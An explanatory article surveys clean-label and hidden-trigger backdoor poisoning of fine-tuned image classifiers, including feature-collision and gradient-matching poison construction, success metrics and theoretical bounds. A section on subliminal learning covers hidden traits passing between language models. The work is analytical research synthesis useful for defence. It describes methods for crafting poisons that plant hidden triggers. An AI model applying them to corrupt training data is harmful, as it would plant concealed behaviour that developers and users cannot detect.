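# When clean-label backdoor poisoning works on fine-tuned models

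## Backdoors, clean labels and fine-tuning

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured patch in a photograph or an odd phrase in a sentence. The model works normally on all other inputs, so tests on ordinary data do not reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant one by data poisoning, which means getting altered examples, known as poisons, into the training data. In a clean-label backdoor attack, every poison has a label that a human checker would accept as correct. In the hidden-trigger form, the trigger is also absent from the poisons and first appears once the model is in use.

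Most of the research, like the example that follows, concerns image classifiers. Attackers can also poison text, and a language model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have no visible connection to the trait (subliminal learning).

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. Training a network from scratch takes a lot of data and computing, so the developer downloads one already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The developer then gathers several hundred pictures of each sign from the web, checks the labels, and fine-tunes the network by continuing its training on those pictures. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, call this common practice and point out that an attacker can leave poisoned pictures online for such a developer to find.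 Here the attacker wants the program to classify a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. Stop signs are the source class, speed-limit signs are the target class, and the sticker is the trigger.

### Three kinds of poison

The oldest method puts the trigger and a false label on the same picture. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs that carried the square, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. It also misclassified a real stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck to it. The attacker in that experiment controlled the entire training process. An attacker who relies on web scraping cannot do that, but the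 poisoned pictures alone are enough. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, planted the same sort of backdoor with only 75 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes.

Such poisons are visibly mislabeled, like a stop sign with a sticker on it that is labeled as a speed-limit sign. A developer who looks at them will notice, and even a crude filter can narrow the search. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a poisoned training set by how poorly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits.

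Turner and colleagues tried the equivalent of putting the sticker only on speed-limit signs and leaving the labels alone. The attack failed. With a quarter of the target class stamped, it passed a 50% success rate on only one of the ten classes. A picture of a speed-limit sign already contains everything the network needs to classify it, so training doesn't push the network to rely on the sticker. They then distorted each picture slightly before stamping it, enough to make its natural features a poor guide to the class but not enough to mislead a person. With 75 of these poisons, the attack passed 50% on half the classes. The training record supports their explanation. The network fitted the poisons at least as well as it fitted clean pictures, but throughout training it kept misclassifying the same poisons when the trigger was removed.

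Those labels are correct, but the sticker is still in the data. Saha and colleagues removed it too, so their poison looks like an ordinary speed-limit sign and carries the label "speed limit". An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers (its features), and a final layer, which uses those numbers to choose a class. Saha and colleagues altered the pixels of target-class pictures, by amounts too small to notice, so that their features came close to those of source-class pictures with the trigger. A final layer trained on such poisons learns to assign the label "speed limit" to that region of feature space, which also contains stop signs with the sticker. In their main tests, the attack made the classifier mislabel more than half of the images with the trigger.

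The closeness holds for the feature extractor the attacker used in the calculation, but the practical threat depends on whether it also holds in the developer's network. Visible-trigger attacks do not depend on this closeness in the same way, because the network can learn the pattern directly from the training pictures.

Standard definitions do not quite fit hidden-trigger attacks, which put no trigger in the poisoned images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe backdoor poisoning as adding a pattern to both the poisoned samples and the test samples. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) likewise defines clean-label attacks as inserting a trigger into target-class images, although it describes the hidden-trigger attack a few lines later.

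"Clean-label" has two meanings as well. Vassilev and colleagues' NIST definition requires only that the attacker does not control the labels, while Turner and colleagues require the labels to look right to a human. If a developer labels every picture by hand, an attack meets the NIST definition whatever the attacker does to the pictures. Turner and colleagues' definition is harder to meet. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) recreated several published attacks and found that some supposedly clean poison images were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

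### Two neighbouring threats

Some poisoning attacks have no trigger. The attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) aims to make a classifier misread one test image, which the attacker picks in advance and never alters. In the running example, this would be one photograph of a stop sign. The poisons rely on the same closeness of features, an idea Saha and colleagues took from this paper. But a backdoor is meant to work on any stop sign that gets the sticker, including signs that nobody had photographed when the attacker made the poisons.

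Papers on triggerless poisoning and papers on backdoors use "target" differently. Shafahi and colleagues call the image to be misclassified the "target" and the class the model assigns it to the "base" class. In most backdoor papers, that assigned class is the "target class". Schwarzschild and colleagues apply the triggerless wording to hidden-trigger attacks, so their "target class" is what Saha and colleagues call the source.

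The other related attack is a backdoor already present in the downloaded weights, the trained network's parameters. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists three routes into a model: poisoned data, malicious code and direct changes to the weights. In an early demonstration of the risk from downloaded models, Gu and colleagues built a backdoored classifier for US traffic signs, then retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network retrained from a clean US classifier. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant in which the attacker poisons the pretraining data and the effect persists through clean fine-tuning.

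In all these cases the downloaded model is corrupt, and the developer's own pictures may be untouched. Clean-label poisoning of fine-tuning data instead corrupts some of the pictures and leaves the downloaded model intact. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends provenance checks and audits of the model file to guard against tampered weights, but neither would help a developer whose model file is exactly what its publisher released.

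### How the developer trains and what the attacker knows

In frozen-feature fine-tuning, the developer keeps the downloaded feature extractor unchanged and trains only a new final layer. Each picture's features therefore stay the same, and a poison whose features were close to those of the stickered stop signs remains close to them. In end-to-end fine-tuning, every layer starts from the downloaded weights and can change, so the poison's features can move during training. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so the attacker has no pretrained extractor to target. Developers can also retrain only some of the layers, as Gu and colleagues did with the last three layers of their traffic-sign network.

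Authors do not use these names consistently. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, uses "fine-tuning" only when the features stay frozen. Shafahi and colleagues use "end-to-end training" for end-to-end fine-tuning, where the network starts from pretrained weights. A claim that an attack "works under fine-tuning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layers were updated.

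What the attacker knows about the victim's network matters just as much. The attacker has the network's weights in a white-box attack, only its architecture (the arrangement and size of its layers) in a grey-box attack, and neither in a black-box attack. An attacker without the weights prepares the poisons on a surrogate model, a stand-in that may or may not represent pictures the way the victim's network does.

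Vassilev and colleagues instead define a white-box attacker as one who knows both the weights and the training data, and they call an attacker who has the weights but not the data grey-box. Shafahi and colleagues assume this second kind of attacker, but Schwarzschild and colleagues classify the same attack as white-box. For poisoned fine-tuning data, access to the weights is the more useful distinction, because a poison's features depend directly on them.

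The attacker cannot know the victim's final weights when putting the pictures online, because the developer has not yet trained the model. At best, the attacker knows the starting weights, and Goldblum and colleagues observe that most transfer learning starts from a few standard public models. If the features are frozen, the attacker then knows nearly all the final weights, since the finished product uses the extractor the developer downloaded. With end-to-end fine-tuning, knowing the starting weights becomes less useful as training goes on. In their table of the original experiments' conditions, Schwarzschild and colleagues list the hidden-trigger attack only under frozen features and white-box knowledge, the combination that suits the attacker best.

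The word "transfer" is confusing here because it has two unrelated senses. In transfer learning, a developer reuses a network trained for one task as the starting point for another. Poisons "transfer" when they were made on one model and still work on a different one, as an attacker using a surrogate model hopes they will. If the attacker and developer downloaded the same network, an attack on transfer learning can succeed without its poisons having to transfer between models.

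### Measuring success

A backdoor attack has to meet two tests. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs the model gets right, must stay about where it was, or the developer will notice and discard the model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

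where $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, $f$ is the trained model and $y$ is the true class of $x$. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. Abbasi and colleagues give the formula without it. On that version a perfectly sound model that ignored the trigger would score 10% on a test set of ten equal classes, and 50% on a set of two.

It also matters which images receive the trigger. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes source-specific triggers from source-agnostic ones. The sticker in the running example is source-specific, so a fair test puts it only on stop signs. Making one trigger work on every class is harder, so the two success rates are not comparable.

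Some papers report accuracy on triggered images instead of the attack success rate, so a lower number means a more successful attack. In the two-class tests of Saha and colleagues, the poisoned models had an average accuracy of 43.7% on triggered source images. They therefore misclassified 56.3% of these images, compared with 1.3% for models trained on clean data. That 56.3% is also the attack success rate, but only because there are two classes, so every misclassified source image is assigned to the attacker's target class. With twenty classes, a wrong answer could be any of nineteen, so Saha and colleagues instead reported a success rate of 69.3% for their twenty-class test. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 43.7% accuracy. Gu and colleagues used another convention in their experiments on handwritten digits. They scored errors against the attacker's false labels, so their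 error of at most 0.09% on triggered digits in the single-target attacks means that the backdoor almost never failed.

Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the limits on the attacker. One limit is how far a poison may differ from the original image. Colour values in a digital image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, and 16/255 allows twice that. Saha and colleagues mostly used 16/255, while Schwarzschild and colleagues set 8/255 for their benchmark. The main version of the attack by Shafahi and colleagues had no fixed limit, only a penalty that grew as the poison moved away from the original. Such limits are an imperfect substitute for a human checker, and they apply only to the poisons. The trigger that Saha and colleagues pasted on at test time was a fully visible patch covering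 just under 2% of the image.

The other limit is the poison budget, the number of training examples the attacker can alter or add. Papers give it as a count or as a share, and the share depends on the denominator. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, 300 poisons were 6% of the target class and 0.6% of the training set. Saha and colleagues added 100 poisons to 800 clean target-class pictures and called this about 12.5% of the target data, though it was just under 6% of the full training set of 1,700 pictures. When they added 400 poisons, they gave the share as 33%, dividing by the clean and poisoned target-class pictures together. It would have been 50% if they had divided by the clean pictures alone, as they did for 100 poisons.

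Even a well-defined poisoned share can be a misleading guide to an attack's success. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, so the number of poisons changed with it. Success rates changed considerably, but not in a consistent direction across attacks, and two attacks swapped places in the ranking as the dataset grew.

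## Theory: why the starting weights should matter

### Feature collision

The hidden-trigger attack needs two pictures that look different to a person but have nearly the same features in one particular network. Let $t$ be an ordinary speed-limit sign and $\tilde{s}$ a stop sign with the sticker on it. Saha and colleagues look for a poison $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z}\ \lVert \varphi(z)-\varphi(\tilde{s})\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z-t\rVert_\infty < \epsilon$$

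where $\varphi$ is the feature extractor. The expression on the left is the squared distance between the features of the poison and those of the stickered stop sign. The condition on the right keeps every colour value of the poison within $\epsilon$ of the speed-limit sign, so a person still sees a speed-limit sign. Shafahi and colleagues, whose triggerless attack uses almost the same formula, call this a feature collision. They think it is possible because the extractor is so complex and nonlinear that a small change in the pixels can produce a large change in the features.

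The formula includes neither the final layer nor the developer's training. The attacker only chooses where the poison lands in feature space, and ordinary training then creates the backdoor. A final layer for two classes multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so it draws a flat boundary through feature space. At first the poison lies on the stop-sign side of that boundary. Because the poison is labeled "speed limit", training counts this as an error and shifts the boundary until the poison is on the other side. The stickered stop signs lie right beside the poison, and none of them is in the training data, so nothing stops the boundary from moving past them as well.

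Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose two networks, A and B, each reduce a picture to two features, and the attacker made the poison using network A.

| Picture | Features in network A | Features in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Stop sign with sticker (not in the training data) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Poison, labelled "speed limit" | (1.1, 2.9) | (3.8, 0.2) |

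Assume the final layer draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Without the poison, both networks put the boundary where the first feature equals 2. The stickered stop sign has a first feature of 1, so both networks classify it correctly.

In network A, the poison tilts the boundary by 45 degrees, to the line where the two features add up to 2. The ordinary signs have totals of 0 and 4 and are still classified correctly. The stickered stop sign also has a total of 4, so network A classifies it as a speed-limit sign. In network B, the same poisoned picture with the same label already lies among the speed-limit signs, so the boundary turns by only 3 degrees. Network B still classifies the stickered stop sign as a stop sign and has no backdoor.

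Shafahi and colleagues measured this tilt in a real network. They retrained only the final layer to tell dogs from fish, with a single poisoned image added to the training data. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. The final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison. They caution that this won't always be possible in attacks on transfer learning. If the examples far outnumber the weights, the final layer may leave the poison misclassified.

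A backdoor requires a larger change to the boundary, which has to move past stickered stop signs in general and not just one known picture. Saha and colleagues therefore made a set of poisons whose features spread over the region occupied by source images with the trigger in varying positions. Their plot of the features before and after training shows the boundary shifting as expected, although only some of the triggered images end up on the wrong side.

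### When the features move

Network B in the table could also be network A after end-to-end fine-tuning, which changes the extractor on which the attacker arranged the collision.

Shafahi and colleagues saw this happen when they retrained every layer of a small pretrained classifier. Their poison was a frog image whose features initially matched those of one specific airplane image. After retraining, the poison's features were close to those of other frogs again, the airplane's features were still close to those of other airplanes, and the decision boundary had barely rotated.

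Training can correct a misclassified poison by moving the boundary or by changing the poison's features. The poison is a picture of a frog with a faint pattern added, and the pattern works only because the early layers respond to it too strongly. When those layers can change, training weakens that response and the poison's features return to those of its own class. Fitting the poison therefore undoes the collision, and Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the attacker's objective and the training objective oppose each other.

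The same reasoning applies when the developer retrains only some of the layers. Retraining any layer before the matched features can break the match. Layers after them receive almost the same numbers for the poison and the stickered stop sign, so retraining those layers can do little to separate the two. A short fine-tuning run that barely changes the early layers may also leave much of the match in place. The attack should therefore weaken as the features move further, but this argument doesn't establish how far they must move to stop it.

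Shafahi and colleagues kept the attack working under end-to-end fine-tuning by blending a faint copy of the airplane into many different frog pictures before making the poisons. The network could not easily learn features that separated all of these frogs from the airplane, so retraining moved the airplane over to the frogs in feature space and left the decision boundary where it was. This works because the poisons contain part of the image to be misclassified. The equivalent in a backdoor attack would be to blend a faint copy of the trigger sticker into the training pictures, so the trigger would no longer be hidden.

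### Gradient matching

A feature collision does not take the victim's training into account. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) does, by treating the attack as a two-level problem. At the inner level, the victim's training finds weights that fit the poisoned data. At the outer level, the attacker chooses small pixel changes to the training images, aiming for a trained network that misclassifies triggered images. An exact solution would require tracing the effect of every pixel through the whole training run, which is infeasible for a deep network.

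Souri and colleagues replace the exact problem with a comparison of gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight in the network, how the error would change if that weight increased slightly, and each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradient that the poisons produce with their correct labels. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient that would result from training openly on stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". The attacker alters the poisons to minimise

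$$1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If the victim takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on the poisons, the attacker's error $L_{\text{adv}}$ changes approximately as follows:

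$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\eta\, g_{\text{train}})\approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\eta\; g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights. When the cosine is positive, a step that trains the network to recognise correctly labelled speed-limit signs also trains it to misread stickered stop signs.

This agreement should survive a change of weights better than a feature match does, for two reasons. First, training on the poisons no longer works against the attacker. Changes to the early layers break a collision, but gradient matching relies on those changes because the gradients cover every layer. Second, the agreement can be rough. A collision fails once a boundary can pass between the poison and the triggered images, but a gradient match helps the attacker as long as the cosine stays above zero, and many small updates in roughly the right direction can add up.

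Neither reason is a proof. A gradient depends on the network's weights, so two gradients that agree in the attacker's surrogate may disagree in the victim's network. Souri and colleagues note that poisons can fit a cleanly trained surrogate too closely, since the victim will train on poisoned data. They therefore retrained the surrogate on the poisons several times while computing them, which brought its gradients closer to those in a victim's training run. The cosine also ignores the size of the gradients, so a poison that the network already classifies confidently can match in direction but have little effect because its gradient is tiny. Souri and colleagues therefore chose to alter pictures with large gradients.

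Souri and colleagues designed the method for victims who train from random weights. They say the collision attack works only when the victim uses a fixed pretrained model that the attacker knows.

### Triggers that are visible in the poisons

If the sticker itself is in the training pictures, the attacker no longer has to predict the victim's features or gradients. Suppose the poisons are stickered stop signs with the false label "speed limit". A network that learns to detect the sticker will make fewer training errors, whatever weights it started from. Researchers call this kind of superficial cue a shortcut.

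Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this intuition into theorems. Their learner chooses any classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data (empirical risk minimisation). They define a learning problem's memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that the learner could label in any way while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. This capacity determines how vulnerable the problem is to a backdoor.

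If the top left corner is black in every ordinary picture, the ordinary data contain no evidence about what a bright corner means, so a few poisons can determine how the model treats one. Manoj and Blum prove a version of this for linear classifiers whose inputs have many more dimensions than the data occupy. In that setting, a random pattern is very likely to work as a trigger, even if the attacker does not know where the data lie. Success depends on the number of poisons, so their share of the training set can shrink towards zero as the clean data grow.

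*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) shows that the best trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, like the black corner, an arbitrarily faint trigger can be enough. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about direction for data with as many dimensions as examples, to within a constant factor. They also prove that strengthening the trigger in the training data beyond a certain point lowers the attack's success rate with a fixed test-time trigger. This happens because the poisons become so easy to classify that they hardly influence the model.

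Correct labels make the shortcut harder to plant, which is why Turner and colleagues first had to make the natural features less useful. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, arrive at a similar requirement by proof. They bound the attack's failure rate in terms of how well the network fits the poisoned training set, under three conditions:

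- Adding the trigger to a target-class picture makes a cleanly trained network fail to recognise it.
- The trigger is similar from one picture to the next, whatever the class.
- The part of the network's response that is due to poisoning is about the same for the trigger alone as for the trigger on a picture.

They show that the third condition can hold when the trigger is a shortcut, which they define as a change to one class that makes two previously inseparable classes separable by a flat boundary. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned, suggest that the trigger must also disrupt the natural features to work reliably. A pattern that did both succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 30% for one that was only a shortcut and 22% for one that only disrupted the natural features.

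### What the formal results leave out

None of these results explains why an attack should work on a fine-tuned model and fail on one trained from scratch. Manoj and Blum assume false labels and a learner that directly outputs a best-fitting classifier, so their analysis does not consider how training moves from the starting weights to the final ones. Flynn and colleagues also assume false labels, along with data from two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters and a linear model. Their training problem has a single best solution, and training reaches it from any starting weights. They saw similar patterns in experiments with a deep network, but their proofs do not cover deep networks.

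The setting Flynn and colleagues study resembles fine-tuning with frozen features, where the final layer is a linear model on fixed inputs. That layer's starting weights hardly matter once training has converged, and the downloaded weights matter only because they determine the features. However, Flynn and colleagues take the features as given, while the hidden-trigger attack depends on how the extractor produces them.

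The bounds of Yu and colleagues are the only ones here that deal expressly with correct labels. They hold for any network of a given width and depth, however it was trained, and so they formally include fine-tuned networks. Their bound on the error rate for clean inputs is

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{clean}}\le \frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}+O\!\left(\frac{WD}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{(1-\alpha)N}}\right)$$

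where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$ is the error rate on the poisoned training set, $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the target class, $m$ is the number of classes, $W$ and $D$ are the network's width and depth, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for bad luck in the sample. With a tenth of the target class poisoned, the first term is about 4.2 times the training error.

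The next term makes the bound hard to apply to fine-tuning, because it grows with the size of the network and shrinks only slowly as examples are added. For a two-class network 512 units wide and 18 layers deep, trained on 1,000 pictures, the term is about 460 times a constant that the theorem does not specify. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so unless that constant is tiny, the bound is uninformative for a large network fine-tuned on a small dataset.

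A more basic limitation of Yu and colleagues' bound on the attack itself is that it assumes both the poisons and the test images contain the trigger. In a hidden-trigger attack, the poisons don't contain it, so the case that such an attack works under fine-tuning depends on the collision and gradient arguments and on experiments.

### The theorem on subliminal learning

The starting weights do have a central role in a theorem about subliminal learning, a different way of passing on hidden behaviour, in which a student model trains to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the term, gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write strings of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls as well. Cloud and colleagues also proved the theorem, which offers an explanation for this result. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate it in a simple form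 in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

The teacher and the student start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small training step on some task, which changes its weights by $\Delta$. The student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The theorem guarantees that this step moves the student at least partly in the direction $\Delta$, unless the outputs on those inputs contain no information about the teacher's change. Even then, the step does not move the student away from the teacher.

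The reasoning is short. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights at $\theta_0$. After the teacher's step, its outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student reduces the squared difference with a step of size $\eta$, its weights change by about $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is then

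$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the overlap cannot be either. The teacher's step reduced the teacher's error on its own task, so a student step in a similar direction tends to reduce the student's error on that task too, even though the student was never trained on it.

The proof requires the same $J$ to appear twice. If the student starts from other weights, its outputs respond differently to weight changes, and the gap between the two models' outputs also includes every accidental difference between them. The overlap can then be positive or negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of guarantee for a network in which the student copies only outputs unrelated to the task. In the paper's small digit classifier, the transfer disappeared when the starting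 weights differed.

The theorem and gradient matching both depend on the overlap between the step a model takes in training and the step that would produce the hidden behaviour. An attacker who uses gradient matching has to alter the data to make that overlap positive, while shared starting weights make it non-negative without this. But the theorem covers only a student that copies a teacher's outputs, so it does not apply to the poisoned road signs, which a person labels by looking at the pictures.

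The guarantee is also limited because it concerns everything the teacher learned in its step, and a backdoor may be only a small part of that. A student can move towards the teacher overall without acquiring the backdoor. Zhang and Chen therefore define a measure of how much of the weight change behind a hidden behaviour can be recovered from the outputs that the student copies. A value near 1 means nearly all of it can be recovered, and a value near 0 means almost none can. In their small convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, the measure was close to zero when the student copied outputs from an unrelated task, and the hidden behaviour did not transfer even though the starting weights were identical.

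Real training also takes many steps, whereas Zhang and Chen describe the theorem as a local result, valid near the shared starting point. As the teacher moves further away, $J$ changes, and many different weight changes can produce similar outputs. The student may then match the teacher's outputs without acquiring the hidden behaviour. Li and colleagues try to extend the argument to many steps by splitting each student update into three parts. One part keeps the guaranteed alignment. They assume that the other two, which come from drift in the weights and from the teacher's other training examples, are noise that averages out. Kitkana and Arora (2026) provide some support in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, where they found weak but mostly positive alignment throughout training in a small digit classifier.

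The proof assumes shared starting weights but does not rule out transfer without them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation of why they help. It proposes that a teacher's preference shifts its outputs in an essentially arbitrary way, and that a student can recover the preference from that shift only if its internal structure is similar to the teacher's. Starting from the same weights can produce that similarity, but training on similar data might too. This explanation is therefore consistent with *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), which found some transfer between language models with different starting weights.

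The theorem's derivation also assumes that the student sees the teacher's full outputs, which for a language model means a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Ordinary text contains only the word or fragment that the teacher picked each time. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) finds that the student's first gradient is nearly the same in both cases. With full probabilities, further training on a few hundred examples is enough to recover the direction of the teacher's change. With sampled text, further training also amplifies the random error in the samples, especially in directions about which the data contain little information, so the student needs far more independent examples.

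## Experiments in which the attacker has the victim's weights

If the feature-collision argument is right, a clean-label attack should work best when the attacker has the victim's starting weights and fine-tuning doesn't change the features. The original experiments began with this case, using poisons made on the same network that the victim then fine-tuned.

### One poison or fifty

Shafahi and colleagues first tested their attack, which has no trigger, on a model with frozen features. The victim took InceptionV3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained a new final layer on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. The attacker added one poisoned image whose features closely matched those of a chosen test picture. In 1,099 runs, each with a different test picture, the classifier misclassified the chosen picture every time, giving the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy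 on the whole test set fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

The attack still succeeded every time when each colour value in the poison could change by at most 2 steps out of 255. With cats added as a third class, it also worked on all 100 pictures tested. An earlier method by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang succeeded 57% of the time on the same dogs and fish.

The perfect score may not carry over to other tasks, because the final layer here had enough weights to fit every training example. A peer reviewer of the paper asked Shafahi and colleagues to tone down their claims about transfer learning or add evidence for them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) retested the collision attack in *SAGE*, giving the attacker the victim's pretrained extractor and 500 poisons among the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials, depending on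 how far the poisons could differ from the originals. Bullseye polytope, whose poisons surround the test picture in feature space, succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials with the same access.

Shafahi and colleagues tested end-to-end fine-tuning on a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, then retrained all its layers on CIFAR-10 with poisons added. A single poison failed, but about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the test picture blended in, made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

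When they tried to have airplanes classified as frogs, the attack worked on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of the 50 airplanes the classifier had been least confident about, presumably because those pictures already lay near the edge of their class. Success rose with the number of poisons. In the example they examined, the attack failed when any one of the collision, the blended copy or the variety of pictures was left out.

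The attacker had the exact starting weights in both experiments, so not knowing them cannot explain why one poison was enough when the features were frozen and fifty were unreliable when they were not. The difference probably arose because training changed the unfrozen weights. But comparing the two success rates does not isolate that effect, since the network, the pictures and the number of classes also differed, and the fifty poisons also used the blended copy.

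The failure of the single poison is better evidence, because its features moved even though the network had already learned CIFAR-10 and had almost nothing new to fit except the poison. A developer who retrains a general-purpose network on road signs would probably change the features more, which should make a collision harder to preserve.

### A trigger that works on unseen pictures

Saha and colleagues also kept the features frozen, but gave the attacker the harder task of planting a backdoor whose trigger could appear anywhere on a picture.

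The main experiment used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and ten randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet classes. In one pair, for example, the attacker wanted the model to classify mountain bikes with the trigger as iPods. For each pair, the victim trained a new final layer on 800 clean pictures of each class, plus 100 poisons.

The trigger worked a little more than half the time, while the poisoned classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures was 98.2%.

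Saha and colleagues then varied the conditions. For the last three tests in the table, they reported only success rates.

| Test | Accuracy on triggered source pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 50 poisons | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| Two classes, 100 poisons (main test) | 43.7% | 56.3% |
| Two classes, 400 poisons | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Two classes, one layer retrained (separate comparison) | 50.4% | 49.6% |
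| Two classes, three layers retrained (separate comparison) | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| Twenty classes | | 69.3% |
| 1,000 classes | | 36% |
| Trigger meant to work on any source class | | 30.7% |

More poisons helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from 50 to 100 poisons raised the success rate by 17 points, and the next 300 added only 22. A larger trigger patch also made the attack stronger. Changing the limit on how far the poisons could differ from the originals had little effect. An attacker therefore gains little by making the poisons more conspicuous, so a checker who spots only the larger alterations is of little use to a developer.

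The comparison between retraining one layer and retraining three is the most relevant to fine-tuning. Retraining three layers instead of one cut the attack's success rate by 14 points from 49.6%, a drop of more than a quarter. The 49.6% is this comparison's own one-layer baseline, so the three-layer result should not be compared with the 56.3% from the main test. The success rate fell, as the theory predicts, but the attack still worked more than a third of the time.

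The experiment froze the first five of AlexNet's eight weight layers, the convolutional layers that do most of the image analysis. It is therefore only a partial test of end-to-end fine-tuning, and the success rate could fall much further when the early layers are trained too.

A later experiment shows that a hidden trigger can still work after the victim retrains every layer if the attacker uses gradient matching instead of collisions. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of detecting poisons in several kinds of training, and for each kind it picked attacks that remain effective. It used the collision attack only where the victim trained just the last layer, and Sleeper Agent, the gradient-matching attack, where the victim fine-tuned the whole network from ImageNet weights.

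With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, Sleeper Agent succeeded on 98.7% of triggered pictures from CIFAR-10 and on 93.6% from STL-10, a similar collection of larger pictures. A developer therefore cannot rely on end-to-end fine-tuning alone to remove a hidden trigger. Pan and colleagues did not vary what the attacker knew about the weights, so the experiment does not show how much that knowledge helped.

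### More classes and other networks

The result for 1,000 classes is weaker than the others, but a classifier guessing at random would pick the attacker's class only 0.1% of the time. Members of the same group later returned to this setting with newer networks. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) ran the attack on six frozen networks: three convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. They used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the same ten pairs and 600 poisons for each pair.

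Average attack success ranged from 34.8% for the convolutional network ResNet50 to 83.9% for the transformer CaiT. The ranking does not follow the type of network or its accuracy on ordinary pictures. CaiT was the most accurate and the easiest to attack, but PatchConv, another accurate transformer, was near the bottom at 38.4%.

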